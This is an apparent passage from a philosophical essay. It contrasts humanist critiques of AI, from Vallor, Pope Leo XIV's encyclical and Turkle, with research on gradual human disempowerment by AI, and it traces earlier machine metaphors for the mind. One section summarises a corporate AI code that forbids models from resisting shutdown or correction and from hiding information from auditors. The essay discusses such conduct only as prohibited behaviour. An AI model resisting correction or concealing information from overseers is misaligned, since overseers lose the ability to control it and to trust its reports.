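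The word "superhuman" doesn't by itself imply this view of human beings. People have called chess programs superhuman for decades without concluding that a person is a device for playing chess, and they still follow human champions. They just mean that the programs play better than any human. Someone can likewise call AI superhuman at many things without implying anything about what else a human being is.

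Vallor's criticism of OpenAI's charter is stronger. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A definition that includes only what people will pay for leaves out playing with a child. Vallor calls this a bait-and-switch because researchers used to aim for a machine equal to the human mind. That history is slightly oversimplified, since Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to judge machines by how they performed in conversation, which is also a task. A company can also adopt a narrow definition for its own purposes without changing how people think of their children.

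As evidence that the narrow view has spread, Vallor describes an experience she says is common. If you point out at a large lecture that ChatGPT is only generating expected patterns of language, someone will probably reply, quite seriously, "But so are we." This is evidence that some people say such things, but it doesn't show how many do, whether they believed it before chatbots existed, or whether they treat anyone differently as a result.

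Daniel Story (2024) doubts that such confusions last. In *Review of The AI Mirror*, which discusses Vallor's 2024 book, he recalls that Arthur Conan Doyle was fooled by photographs of fairies at Cottingley. People later learned what a photograph can and can't prove, and Story expects them to adjust to language models in the same way. That seems likely for the mistake of thinking that a chatbot has feelings, but less certain for the mistake of thinking that a person is a kind of chatbot. The girls who made the Cottingley pictures eventually admitted faking them. A low opinion of human nature is harder to disprove, particularly if people who hold it begin to behave in ways that confirm it.

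Vallor uses history to connect how people see themselves to power. Throughout the industrial age, she writes, those who profited from other people's labour tried to make workers see themselves as flawed and interchangeable machines. Labour and human rights movements resisted by insisting on standards that had nothing to do with output. If people stopped believing in those standards, the movements would lose their best arguments. This argument fits the weak version of the worry.

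The same history can be read against her. By her own account, employers promoted the machine view for a few hundred years, and people kept resisting. They also had bargaining power, because the factories needed their work. AI could remove that need even if workers firmly believe in human worth.

In autumn 2024 Vallor gave New Humanist a different explanation. People are willing to believe in superhuman AI, she said, because they have lost faith in human power. They see corrupt leaders making terrible decisions and think that perhaps machines will do better. If so, failing institutions lead to the low opinion of human beings, and repairing those institutions, such as a county benefits office, might improve people's view of themselves more than any change in how engineers talk.

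Vallor also expects some people to react the other way. The philosopher Albert Borgmann noticed in 1984 that people often begin to value a practice again when a technology has nearly replaced it, and she points to the revival of home cooking after the microwave oven. AI that treats people as slow pattern-matchers could provoke a similar reaction. This possibility weakens the argument for alarm, because if AI can push people's self-understanding in either direction, we can't predict the direction from the technology alone.

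Some of Vallor's claims about AI are out of date. She told New Humanist that AI tools "don't reason or understand at all", and that even the latest models couldn't explain how to take a goat across a river in a boat. They recommended several pointless crossings because the question resembled a famous puzzle that also includes a wolf and a cabbage. This example is evidence only about the models of 2024. AI now outperforms experts on many tasks, including some that require long and original reasoning, so the general claim that AI only repeats common patterns no longer holds.

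Vallor also said that AI can reflect only the past, because the past is all the data it has. Lee (2025), in *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror*, considers this the book's most original claim, though he finds the book's practical proposals short on institutional detail. Taken literally, Vallor's claim is wrong, because a system that solves a previously unsolved problem has gone beyond its data. A narrower claim about moral imagination may still hold. Vallor cares most about this ability to want a different kind of future, and a new proof doesn't require anybody to want anything new. But she gives no reason why a machine could never suggest a moral idea worth adopting. If one did, people would still have to decide whether to adopt it.

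Her core argument doesn't depend on what AI can do. If a human being is more than a performer of tasks, no set of task scores makes a machine more than human. Better AI makes this point more urgent, because the comparison becomes more tempting as machines outperform people more often. But it also removes an easy defence. In 2024, someone defending the caseworkers could say that the software made silly mistakes. Once the software makes fewer mistakes than they do, the defender has to name something good about a human decision other than performance.

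One possible loss is the chance for claimants to argue with a person. Vallor borrows the phrase "space of reasons" from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars to describe the practice of justifying what one says and asking others to do the same. She holds that an opaque AI system can't take part, because it has no conception of its own program to discuss. Hudson (2025), in *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror*, disagrees, because justifying what one says sounds to him like something language models can do. He adds that ELIZA already gave people the experience of being "heard and understood", and asks what more anyone could require.

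Weizenbaum could have answered Hudson from experience, since he had watched people feel understood by a program that understood nothing. Hudson's argument is more persuasive for current models, which can state their reasons and respond to objections. But a claimant would still want to know whether the reasons she hears actually produced the decision, and whether anybody can change it.

Hudson also objects that Vallor paints the leaders of the technology industry as villains, which hides how complicated the issues are. This objection matters for her argument about power, which relies partly on a claim about their motives. Vallor says that their "AI theology" seeks to overwrite human agency with an imagined superhuman intelligence, and supporting that would need evidence about what particular people want. In another passage that Hudson quotes, Vallor writes that opaque systems offer those in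 power "a virtually bulletproof accountability shield". That claim needs much less evidence, because officials can hide behind such a system without holding any particular view of human nature, as the history of MiDAS suggests.

### A judgement nobody answers for

The Vatican published Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) on 25 May. It is the pope's first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, and LaPresse (2026) counts 245 numbered points in its five chapters. The third chapter, *Technology and Dominance*, contains most of what it has to say about machines and people. Its argument can be put like this:

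1. Efficiency, control and profit increasingly settle personal, social and economic questions by themselves. Leo, following Pope Francis, calls this the technocratic paradigm.
2. AI can speed up this process, and a few large companies control much of the computing power and data behind it.
3. Where efficiency is the only standard, people become "mere cogs", and others value them mainly for the results they produce.
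4. When an algorithm then decides who is worthy of a job or a benefit, its verdict looks neutral. Those it excludes find it hard to object, and nobody takes responsibility.
5. But human worth does not depend on results, and a machine cannot bear responsibility for a judgement.
6. So people must remain answerable for such judgements, and others must be able to challenge them.

The argument turns to power when it discusses verdicts that appear neutral. Paragraph 103 warns that political responsibility disappears along with empathy, and that injustice then goes unnoticed. This part of the argument depends surprisingly little on how people see themselves. Even a claimant with a firm sense of her own dignity will struggle to argue with a number, and an official may trust the number because it looks objective, without thinking any less of people.

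Leo also brings in power earlier than the strong version of the worry does. In paragraphs 92 to 94, a standard of efficiency has already taken hold, and it turns people into cogs. The industrialists Vallor describes also had power first, and they promoted the machine view because it suited them. If Leo and Vallor are both right, a low view of human beings may help keep such an arrangement in place, but something else created it.

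Paragraph 105 of the encyclical defines accountability much as Bovens does, but it doesn't specify a forum and adds that someone must repair any harm. The MiDAS and OpenClaw cases support only the last step of the encyclical's argument here.

In paragraph 99, Leo says that AI often surpasses people in speed and computing capacity, but has no body, feels no joy or pain, and does not know from within what love or responsibility means. He adds that what developers call learning is statistical adaptation, whereas a person grows through choices, mistakes and forgiveness. Yet a paragraph earlier he says that any statement about AI risks going out of date quickly, and that the internal workings of these systems remain largely unknown even to their designers. It is hard to see how he can then be so sure that these systems do not understand what they produce.

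A reader who does not share Leo's faith can accept some of these claims and not others:

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The grandeur of humanity is a gift from God | Theology |
| Every person has inalienable dignity | Theology for Leo, though secular human rights law says much the same |
| AI has no body, feelings or conscience | Observation for the body, philosophy of mind for the rest |
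| People grow in wisdom partly through a spiritual perspective | Theology, at least in Leo's sense of "spiritual" |
| Somebody must answer for decisions about people's lives | Political argument |
| Concentrated control of data and computing escapes public oversight | Evidence about companies and governments |
| Grace is the authentic way to become more than human | Theology |

The claims about accountability and concentrated power would hold even if there were no God. It is less clear whether the same is true of the claim that worth does not depend on results. Many secular people believe that claim but disagree about why it is true, while Leo at least offers an explanation.

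A secular critic could accept the demand for accountability and reject the rest of the argument as unnecessary. The fault in paragraph 103 is that nobody answers for the judgement, which can also happen in a human bureaucracy. The county would meet most of Leo's demands, without settling what a human being is, if software made fewer wrongful denials and the office kept a caseworker with the authority and time to overturn them.

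Leo would probably say that this leaves out mercy. Paragraph 102 quotes Pope Francis's remark that automated systems do not know compassion, forgiveness, or the hope that people can change. Paragraph 103 treats these as political acts and not just as feelings. The point is persuasive even without the theology. A caseworker who excuses a missed deadline may be paying someone the rules exclude, and the payment would then count as a mistake in the federal error rate. If officials judge software or caseworkers by that rate, neither will make such exceptions. But discretion also allows favouritism, because a caseworker who can forgive one family can refuse another because she dislikes them.

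In the Economy of Communion's *A love letter to humanity*, Luigino Bruni draws a practical rule from the encyclical. A manager who has to dismiss someone may rely on an algorithm, but must still speak to that employee in person. This would at least stop people from learning of their dismissal from an automated message. Whether it protects anyone depends on what the manager is allowed to do. If the manager can only read out the algorithm's conclusion, the employee still has nobody to argue with.

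### Improving people and replacing them

The encyclical addresses self-image most directly in paragraphs 112 and 113, where Leo describes people tempted to see themselves as projects to optimise. He then turns to transhumanism, the hope of using technology to extend human abilities and lifespans, and to posthumanism, which questions whether human beings should remain at the centre. When Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads the Vatican's doctrinal office, presented the text, he limited his criticism to some forms of posthumanism, which he said go so far as to suggest replacing humanity (Fernandez, 2026). He contrasted these with the encyclical's examples of people who have made history more human, including Marie Curie, Dorothy Day, and the nurses and parents whom Leo calls martyrs of everyday life. Leo writes in paragraph 126 that humanity "must not be replaced or surpassed".

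A transhumanist can agree that nobody should replace humanity and still want to surpass some of its limits. People already do this with vaccines and pacemakers. Someone who trains for a marathon treats her body as a project without believing that she is only a body. On this view, wanting a better memory or a longer life shows how much a person values being alive, and the choice should be hers. The transhumanist could add that if worth does not depend on abilities, as Leo holds, then gaining new abilities cannot take it away.

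Part of Leo's reply is theological. He believes that people do become more than they are, but through grace, and that a human life has a given shape that they should receive with gratitude. A transhumanist who doesn't believe in God has no reason to accept this. Leo's account of the technocratic paradigm gives him a second reply, which doesn't depend on belief in God. Optimising requires a measure, and somebody has to choose it. The marathon runner chose her own measure. A warehouse worker who takes a drug to stay alert through a double shift may describe it as self-improvement, but her employer chose the measure, and once enough of her colleagues take the drug, she may not be able to refuse it.

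Self-image could plausibly affect power here, because people who already think of themselves as projects may not ask who set the target. Osler's step-counting citizens are an example. Transhumanists can fairly reply that people can learn to ask that question while still improving themselves. A study would be needed to find out whether people who track and enhance themselves ask it less often than others.

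## Where do humanist critics and disempowerment researchers disagree?

Weizenbaum, Vallor and Leo think people can lose something important by accepting a false picture of themselves, while Kulveit and colleagues think people can lose control of society even if they see themselves accurately. Both groups would be uneasy about a county office that dismissed its caseworkers, but they would explain the loss differently and would not always give its director the same advice.

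| Question | Humanist critics | Disempowerment researchers |
|---|---|---|
| What causes the loss? | A false picture of the human being | Machines that compete better than people |
| Must AI be highly capable? | No, people only have to defer to it | Capable enough that institutions stop needing people |
| What do people lose? | A way of living, including judgement and giving reasons | Influence over the outcomes they want |
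| Can satisfied people lose it? | Yes | Yes, though this fits badly with their definition of alignment |
| What if AI progress stopped tomorrow? | The loss goes on | The loss goes on for a while, then levels off |

Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to outcompete people in almost every social function, from paid work to companionship, so a manager's high opinion of human judgement can do little more than delay automation. Vallor gives that opinion much more weight, because people resist by appealing to standards they believe in.

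The contrast is less sharp in Vallor's interview with New Humanist. She says that people cede power when they let AI think and decide for them, or lose it to "the human institutions that decide to replace us with it". A firm that replaces its staff because software is cheaper fits that description, even if nobody there holds a false view of human beings. So even on Vallor's account, people may lose power without changing how they see themselves, which counts against the strong version of the worry.

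Humanist critics' concerns also depend less on AI being capable than disempowerment researchers' do. Vallor cites Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise* as an early treatment of which powers are too valuable to surrender. In the story, a computer questions one chosen citizen and works out the result of a national election from his answers. Asimov's computer is extremely capable, but citizens would lose the practice of voting just as completely if its predictions were poor and they accepted them anyway.

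Kulveit and colleagues' account requires AI good enough for institutions to stop needing people, though they don't assume any single transformative advance. Even a crude chatbot can spread a low opinion of human beings, but collecting taxes or running a police force takes more capable AI. Progress in AI therefore supports their account much more than the humanists'.

The researchers' definition of alignment depends only on whether people get what they want, which suggests that people who are content with their lives aren't losing anything. Yet Kulveit and colleagues also describe states with less crime, less petty corruption and better services, where citizens still vote but no longer have much influence. They compare the future of human culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better means of making and sharing their art than before but remain marginal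 in the countries around them. They write that a culture full of AI companions and AI-made entertainment is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they worry that people would be less able to steer it if it turned harmful.

The humanists would say that losing influence over decisions is bad in itself. If the benefits office were guaranteed to pay every family the right amount forever, most of what Kulveit and colleagues fear from it would disappear, though they would still regret that people could no longer direct it towards other ends. Vallor's objection would hardly change, because nobody in the county would have to give a neighbour reasons for a decision any more. No one can offer such a guarantee, so both camps have grounds to object to real offices. But someone who values influence as protection might trade some of it for a safer system, while someone who values giving reasons would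 make sacrifices to keep that practice even when it protects nobody.

The two accounts differ most clearly in what they imply would happen if AI progress stopped tomorrow. Vallor's suggests that the harm would continue, since she traces the machine view of people to the industrial age and already sees it in schools that train children to produce expected test answers. Leo's technocratic paradigm also predates chatbots. On the disempowerment researchers' account, firms and offices would keep installing the models they already have, perhaps for years, but would stop where people were still cheaper or better. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for jobs they think machines will take, but this might reverse sooner, since a halt would give people a reason to start again.

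A halt would therefore help test the first two links. If respect for human judgement kept falling long after automation levelled off, the humanists would have the better explanation. If it recovered once jobs were safe, self-image had probably been following the economy. Researchers could test this on a small scale in occupations where automation has stalled.

### What they say about each other's fears

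Vallor calls the threat from artificial general intelligence "negligible" and says fear of it has drawn attention away from a necessary conversation about how human intelligence can grow alongside AI, according to *The AI Mirror*, Smith and Bakiner's (2025) review of her book. She does see an existential risk in AI, but the headline of Vox's *Shannon Vallor says AI does present an existential risk* (2024) adds that it is "not the one you think". In the New Humanist interview, she describes the danger as people forgetting their capacity to remake themselves just when they need it most.

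She dismisses the other risk because she thinks machines have no lived experience and so can't grasp what their data represent. She told Nautilus that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who warns about superhuman AI, is "so far out over his skis" when he talks about knowledge and experience. According to Smith and Bakiner, she expects machines to do badly at interpreting past events, comparing cases from different settings and weighing conflicting values. But current models are good at much of this work. That doesn't show that they experience anything, but a system can be dangerous without having experiences.

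Kulveit and colleagues would probably answer that Vallor has dismissed a different risk from theirs, since their argument doesn't require a machine mind that wants power. Her remark about institutions that replace people suggests she could accept much of that argument. She also agrees with Bengio that unreliable AI in defence and critical infrastructure is dangerous and urgently needs governing, so their practical disagreement is smaller than their quarrel over the word "superhuman" makes it look.

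Humanists, in turn, would probably object to how Kulveit and colleagues describe people. The researchers write about "human labor and cognition" as things that institutions rely on, and about making institutions robust to "human obsolescence". Vallor might well think this language reflects the machine view of people, despite the researchers' good intentions. But someone can describe how a state depends on its clerks without thinking that the clerks have no other worth.

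Leo's comment on alignment is closer to the researchers' position. In paragraph 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas* he writes that aligning AI with values is not enough if a few people choose the values. Kulveit and colleagues had written sixteen months earlier that methods of aligning AI systems with their designers' intentions are "not sufficient", but for a different reason. Leo objects to who chooses the values, which puts him nearer to Davidson, who expects power to concentrate in a few human hands. Kulveit and colleagues would probably reply that competition would go on replacing people even if a whole electorate chose the values. If they are right, a fair vote on what AI should value would be worth having but would not stop the caseworkers from being replaced.

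### Advice for the benefits office

Suppose the office has twenty caseworkers and receives 1,000 applications a month. For 900 of them, someone only has to check an income against a limit. The other 100 require judgement about questions such as whether to excuse a missed deadline.

The humanists would probably let software handle the 900. Weizenbaum counted such checks as calculation, and Vallor wants AI to cut the "time burden of mundane administrative processes". Five caseworkers might stay to handle the difficult cases, with more time for each family than before, and by Vallor's standards the office may even have improved. She would advise the director to discuss in public what the office is for, so that nobody compares the remaining five with the software on speed alone.

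Kulveit and colleagues would have reason to worry about the fifteen who left. They argue that officials use discretion in applying every law, and discretion matters in routine work too. A caseworker who checks incomes all day may notice that a new rule is cutting off every family with seasonal work and tell a newspaper. If twenty caseworkers refuse an unlawful instruction, the office stops, but if five refuse, the director can send their cases to the software as well. So the researchers might advise keeping people in some of the routine work, though Vallor would see little reason for the cost.

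The two sides could swap positions on appeals. Kulveit and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, an AI delegate that argues faithfully for a person's interests. It might find the office's mistake and win back a family's food aid overnight. The humanists would be glad that the family could eat, but would point out that no official had to explain anything.

A benefits office also faces less competition than a firm. A county that keeps its caseworkers doesn't lose claimants to the county next door. The pressure on it comes from its budget and from federal penalties for errors, both of which legislators could ease. The values of voters and officials can therefore affect the outcome more than they could in a company with cheaper rivals.

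### What each camp would do

Vallor's main remedy is what she calls technomoral wisdom. As Smith and Bakiner explain it, engineers, entrepreneurs and policymakers would bring honesty, justice and civility to their work, along with intellectual virtues such as humility and open-mindedness. They note that Vallor offers little guidance on governing AI, though they think it wrong to ask too much of one book. In her *Noema* essay, she more specifically suggests making tax relief for wealthy companies depend on indicators such as health, sustainability and social trust, and using AI to expose corruption. She also told New Humanist that people need to use AI "much more selectively and wisely", which in practice would mean adopting it more slowly and debating in public where it belongs.

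However, one company's wisdom doesn't constrain its competitors. The tax proposal partly avoids this problem because it would apply to every large company in a country. But it relies on indicators, and Vallor objects to judging people by measurable output. She would have to explain why companies wouldn't learn to raise their social trust scores without earning any trust.

Kulveit and colleagues first propose tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. They would also track how complex laws become, as a sign of whether people can still understand them. To limit AI's role, they suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI's ownership of assets and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. They would strengthen institutions with faster and more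 representative democratic procedures. Even so, they say nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

Disempowerment researchers expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more a limit costs a firm, the more the firm gains by evading it, and countries that adopt limits may fall behind countries that don't. Redistribution also has a drawback, because people who live on state payments lose the leverage they had as taxpayers.

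The researchers' remedies also include cultural norms that support human agency. They doubt that more direct democracy would be enough, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful cultural change. Faster elections are of little use to people who no longer want a say, so the institutional remedies depend partly on values that the humanists want to cultivate, even if competition is the main cause of the loss of control. This argument supports the weak version of the worry, but it is about what could happen and doesn't show that such norms have ever slowed automation.

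### Microsoft's humanist code

In September 2026, Microsoft AI released a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for the company's own MAI models. It begins with the premise that "people matter more than AI" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Two days later, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, went further. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) calls AI systems "internally hollow" and argues that believing they have rights would fundamentally change what it means to be human. Much of this resembles the view of Vallor, who calls an AI tool "dark inside".

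Microsoft has adopted the humanists' view of machines but not their doubts about building more powerful ones, so its plans conflict with Vallor's views. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) starts from the common definition of general AI as matching human performance "at all tasks", and describes superintelligence as going far beyond that. Vallor objects to this comparison. Microsoft is also trying to build superintelligence, although *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company will put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman considers controlling such a system an immense challenge, whereas Vallor calls the threat negligible.

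*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes the main rules in Microsoft's code. A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, and must not hide information from human auditors. It needs new authorisation to continue autonomous work past an agreed stopping point. If it could complete a task only by meaningfully violating the code, it must fail the task.

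These rules could make AI easier to hold to account, because investigators would have records to examine and operators could stop a system that went wrong. But the rules address AI systems that disobey instructions, while Kulveit and colleagues worry about institutions that drift even though every system follows its instructions. The county could replace all its caseworkers with a model that always follows instructions and still comply with every rule that Hennis describes.

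Leo's question about who chooses the values also applies to Microsoft's code. The code ranks first, the policies of the organisation that deploys the model come second, and the user's preferences come third. In the benefits office, the county would set the policies and its staff would be the users. A claimant who never uses the software would have no place in that order, though the code does not alter her legal rights. In Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Suleyman describes the code as a constitution of sorts. The public had six weeks to comment on it, but Microsoft decides which comments to accept.

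The draft can't yet show how a model behaves, because Microsoft says it is not using the draft in training and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The draft is weak evidence about values. A large company evidently expects people to like hearing that they matter more than machines, which would be odd if respect for human beings had already collapsed. However, a company gives up little by publishing such a sentence.

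The rule that a model must sometimes fail its task could cost Microsoft more, since customers may prefer a model that finishes. Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI chief* that Suleyman wants leading AI companies to coordinate on safety and disclose to third parties how capable their models are. Such an agreement might reduce the pressure to drop costly rules. The code doesn't yet cover the other models Microsoft hosts, so a customer who tires of a model's refusals may be able to switch to one that refuses less often without leaving Microsoft.

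## Have earlier technologies changed how people see themselves?

Vallor and Leo both think the problem began before AI. If they are right, earlier machines may already have changed how people see themselves in the way some fear AI will. European writers have compared people with clocks, steam engines, telegraphs and computers. Such a comparison supports the first link only if the machine came before the idea, the people who made the comparison believed it, and it spread from scholars to everybody else.

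### Clocks, engines and telegraphs

In the 1630s René Descartes described the human body as a machine like a clock, a mill or the water-driven statues in royal gardens. In his *Treatise on Man*, published after his death, he compared nerves to the pipes of the garden fountains and muscles to their mechanical springs. He meant this as physiology. He thought a foot draws back from a fire because threads pull and fluid flows, without the soul deciding anything.

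Descartes compared the body, but not the mind, with clockwork. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he argued that people could tell a machine in human shape from a real person because it could not give a sensible answer to whatever they said to it. The comparison with clockwork sharpened his idea of what is special about people, which was thought and speech. Chatbots have since made that test unreliable, for the reason Capraro gives about fluent language.

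Julien Offray de La Mettrie, a French army doctor, dropped Descartes's exception for the human mind in *Man a Machine* (1747). He called the body a machine that winds its own springs and counted thinking among the things it does. But he drew much of his evidence from medicine, noting that sleep, hunger, opium and wine change the mind by changing the body. Frederick the Great, who gave him refuge in Berlin, later said that the idea came to La Mettrie during a fever on a military campaign, when he noticed his thinking fail along with his body. If that is true, La Mettrie used clockwork to express an idea he got from being ill.

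The dates also give us little reason to think that clocks caused the idea. Europeans had built mechanical clocks for more than three centuries before Descartes wrote, and Aristotle had compared moving animals with automatic puppets about two thousand years before him. The machine view didn't become common sense either. La Mettrie's book caused such outrage that he had to leave the Netherlands.

Steam engines are a better example, because physicists found a real connection between the machine and the body. Engineers wanted to know how much work they could get from a given amount of heat, which led to a general theory of energy. Hermann von Helmholtz, who set out the conservation of energy in 1847, said in an 1854 lecture that an animal's body obtains its heat and force in the same way as a steam engine, though it uses them differently. The comparison had a physical basis, since food and coal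 both release energy that scientists can measure.

In *The Human Motor* (1990), the historian Anson Rabinbach describes how physiologists then began to study the worker as a motor that runs down, where moralists had blamed idleness on weak character. In Turin, Angelo Mosso built a device that recorded a finger repeatedly lifting a weight until it could lift no more, which gave him a curve of fatigue. In 1904 a German scientist, Wilhelm Weichardt, even announced a vaccine against tiredness, so some of these scientists evidently meant the comparison literally.

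Even here, the comparison is older than the theory of engines. In the eighteenth century, the physicist Charles-Augustin de Coulomb measured how much work a man could do in a day, and James Watt rated his engines by comparing them with horses. Rabinbach's evidence also comes mainly from scientists, engineers and reformers, so it can't show whether a weaver thought of herself as a motor. The motor view was not simply degrading, because reformers could use a fatigue curve to argue for a shorter working day.

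Telegraph wires became a popular image for nerves. In 1851 the Berlin physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond compared the brain to a central telegraph office, where the soul receives dispatches from the edges of its empire and sends orders to the muscles. The comparison still includes someone in the office who reads the messages, so it leaves the older view of human beings largely unchanged.

In *Networking* (2001), the literary scholar Laura Otis finds that the telegraph and the study of nerves influenced each other. Luigi Galvani's experiments on frogs' legs led Alessandro Volta to the battery, which made the electric telegraph possible. An anatomist, Samuel Thomas Soemmerring, built one of the earliest electric telegraphs in 1809. Physiologists then used the telegraph to explain the nerves. Du Bois-Reymond said that the animal body had contained the model for the telegraph long before anyone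 built one.

Otis also reads novelists and essayists, who had a wider audience. In an 1891 magazine essay called "Mental Telegraphy," Mark Twain suggested that thoughts pass between minds at a distance. So a word from machinery had reached ordinary magazine readers, but Twain used it to credit people with an extra power.

### How psychologists came to see the mind as a computer

Historians can follow the computer case much more closely, because some of the people involved lived to comment on it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Mind as Computer*, proposed that scientists' tools suggest theories to them. In a later chapter, *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, they defend this view with letters and emails from Simon, whose remark about the ant had angered Weizenbaum. Their argument has two steps:

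1. Scientists who use a new tool every day start to see what they study in terms of that tool.
2. Other scientists are more likely to accept the resulting theory once they use the tool too.

Simon fits the account of discovery well. In the summer of 1954 he learned to program the IBM 701, and later that summer he began to think of people and computers as systems that manipulate symbols. His theory of the mind then took on features of the machine. For example, computers of the time did one thing at a time, so Simon found it natural to suppose that people do too. No experiment had required that assumption, so it is unusually good evidence that a machine shaped an idea about people.

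Simon meant the comparison between minds and computers literally. In 1957 he announced that the world now contained machines "that think, that learn, and that create". When the mathematician Richard Bellman called this irresponsible, Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell replied that they used the words in exactly the same sense as for human behaviour. Decades later, Simon told Gigerenzer and Goldstein that he did not consider it a metaphor to call the mind a computer. He regarded programs that simulate thought as theories, with the same standing as the equations of physics.

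Other psychologists took much longer to agree. By 1969, Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies had still not used its computer to simulate thinking, even though one of the centre's founders, George Miller, already favoured the new psychology. In 1965 and 1966, staff spent 56 of the machine's 83 hours of weekly use on debugging and maintenance. At Carnegie Mellon, Simon had research money for simulation from about 1961, yet most of the younger psychologists he tried to recruit "did not become believers". According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, this changed when personal computers entered laboratories in the late 1970s.

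Their account of acceptance is weak because the "everyday tool" condition is flexible enough to fit either outcome. Harvard's psychologists had a computer, which could have explained their taking up the theory, but since they did not, the computer's unreliability becomes the explanation. The dates also don't fit the argument neatly. Simon estimated that the number of Carnegie Mellon researchers working in the new way had doubled or tripled between about 1973 and 1979, but the Apple II went on sale only in 1977, so some of the growth probably came before it. In 1967, Ulric Neisser's influential textbook *Cognitive Psychology* had already compared the psychologist's task with working out how someone has programmed a computer.

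Comparing many laboratories would give a better test. If those that got usable computers earlier also accepted the theory earlier, and had not already leaned towards it, the computer would be a likely cause. A second example from Gigerenzer and Goldstein supports their general claim about tools. Psychologists rarely described perception or judgement as a kind of statistical inference until inferential statistics became standard in their own research, around 1955. Because a statistical test isn't a machine, this example also suggests that machines have no special influence on theories.

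Simon found their explanation of the slow acceptance convincing, but he thought they gave the computer too much credit for the discovery. He wrote that only people who were already wondering how to describe humans as processors of information could have thought of using a computer to do so. His research on how people in organisations make decisions had made him one of them. By his account, the idea led him to the computer, which then made the idea concrete.

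The way people organised their work also inspired the computer. During the French Revolution, the engineer Gaspard de Prony used Adam Smith's division of labour to produce enormous tables of logarithms. A few leading mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight trained people prepared the work, and 70 or 80 unskilled workers did millions of additions and subtractions. Charles Babbage then designed machines to replace the unskilled workers. A century and a half later, Simon used the computer to describe people.

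The intervening history of calculation matters even more for the worry about AI. In the Enlightenment, a gift for arithmetic was a mark of genius. After Prony had unskilled workers do sums by following rules, educated people mostly concluded that sums don't take much intelligence, rather than that genius is mechanical. By the 1940s, the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos was employing low-paid women to repeat a single operation, such as cubing a number, and pass on the result. Simon then linked calculation with intelligence again. Successive generations thus drew opposite conclusions about people from the success of mechanical calculation, and they could do so again with AI.

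Simon asked whether the mind is like a computer, which is a different question from Alan Turing's earlier one of whether a computer could be like a mind. Someone can confidently answer yes to Turing's question without changing their view of people, so excitement about clever machines is poor evidence that people see themselves differently.

### What children said about computers

While psychologists were learning to think of the mind as a computer, Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, was studying people outside psychology as they first encountered computers. For *The Second Self* (2005), first published in 1984, she talked to children, students, engineers, hackers and owners of personal computers. In *What Are We Thinking About When We Are Thinking About Computers?*, she describes her methods as ethnographic and clinical, and says she observed and interviewed hundreds of children over twenty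 years.

Merlin, an early electronic toy, played noughts and crosses. Its makers had programmed it to make occasional mistakes, so moves that beat it once would usually fail the next time. A seven-year-old called Robert watched a friend win, tried the same moves, got a draw and accused Merlin of being a "cheating machine". An earlier generation could have looked at a toy's gears to see how it worked. Children who opened toys like Merlin found only a chip, a battery and some wires, which didn't show them how the toy worked, so they argued about what it knew and whether it had feelings.

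The toys also affected what the children said about people. Turkle (1996), in *They Are Our Future*, explains that children had traditionally defined people by comparing them with their "nearest neighbours", pets such as dogs and cats. Pets have desires too, so children set people apart by their ability to speak and reason. When computers that seemed able to reason became the nearest neighbours, the children said that people were special because they could feel. David, aged twelve, expected computers as smart as people to do many of the jobs, but he thought people would still run the restaurants, taste the food, love their families and go to church.

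This is the best evidence in the four cases that a machine changed how people outside a profession saw human beings. But the children defined people by how they differ from the machine, while the worry predicts that people will see themselves as similar to it. The evidence also has considerable limits. Turkle did not draw a random sample and does not report how many children reasoned like David. She did not interview the same children before they met computers, so her claim about how children used to define people relies on a general picture of earlier childhood.

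Psychologists and children who encountered the same generation of machines both accepted that a computer could think, but they disagreed about whether thinking is what matters most in a person. The children's answer protects human control less than it first seems to. If people are special because they feel, judgement can be left to computers, and a benefits office can hand all its decisions to software and keep staff to comfort the claimants. The future David described has plenty of love and food, but he did not mention anybody making decisions.

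In *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (2007), Turkle calls the children's view of people as "emotional machines" fragile, because robots and digital pets had since started to present themselves as having feelings and needs. She had made a similar prediction in 1995, preserved by Elon University. She thought machines that researchers described in the language of biology could have the effect critics had feared from purely logical ones, because people would find it harder to say what was special about the human mind. Today's leading models are neural networks and produce fluent text about emotion, so children in the 2020s find it harder than David did to say what makes people special.

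Some children had already stopped caring whether an animal on display was alive. In 2006 Turkle described a Darwin exhibition with live Galapagos turtles that hardly moved. A twelve-year-old girl said that, for all the turtles did, "you didn't have to have the live ones". Her father was baffled, because to him the point was that they were real. A claimant who felt that way about caseworkers would see no reason to insist on a human one. But the girl was talking about turtles, and she might have objected strongly to replacing a grandmother with a robot.

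Turkle had also seen the opposite reaction. In *Whither Psychoanalysis in Computer Culture?* (2004), she recalls teaching Freud's theory of verbal slips at MIT in 1981. Freud's example was a chairman who opens a meeting by declaring it closed, which Freud took as a sign of mixed feelings. A computer science student objected that the mind stores "closed" as "open" with a minus sign. The student said the chairman had simply lost the sign: "a bit has been dropped".

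The student explained a person's behaviour in machine terms and dismissed the question of what he wanted, which is exactly the worry. She also worked in MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where people assumed that the mind was a machine. At the time, Turkle wondered whether the whole culture was moving from meaning to mechanism. By 2004, Turkle had decided that what was happening was far more complicated.

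### How a description could change the people it describes

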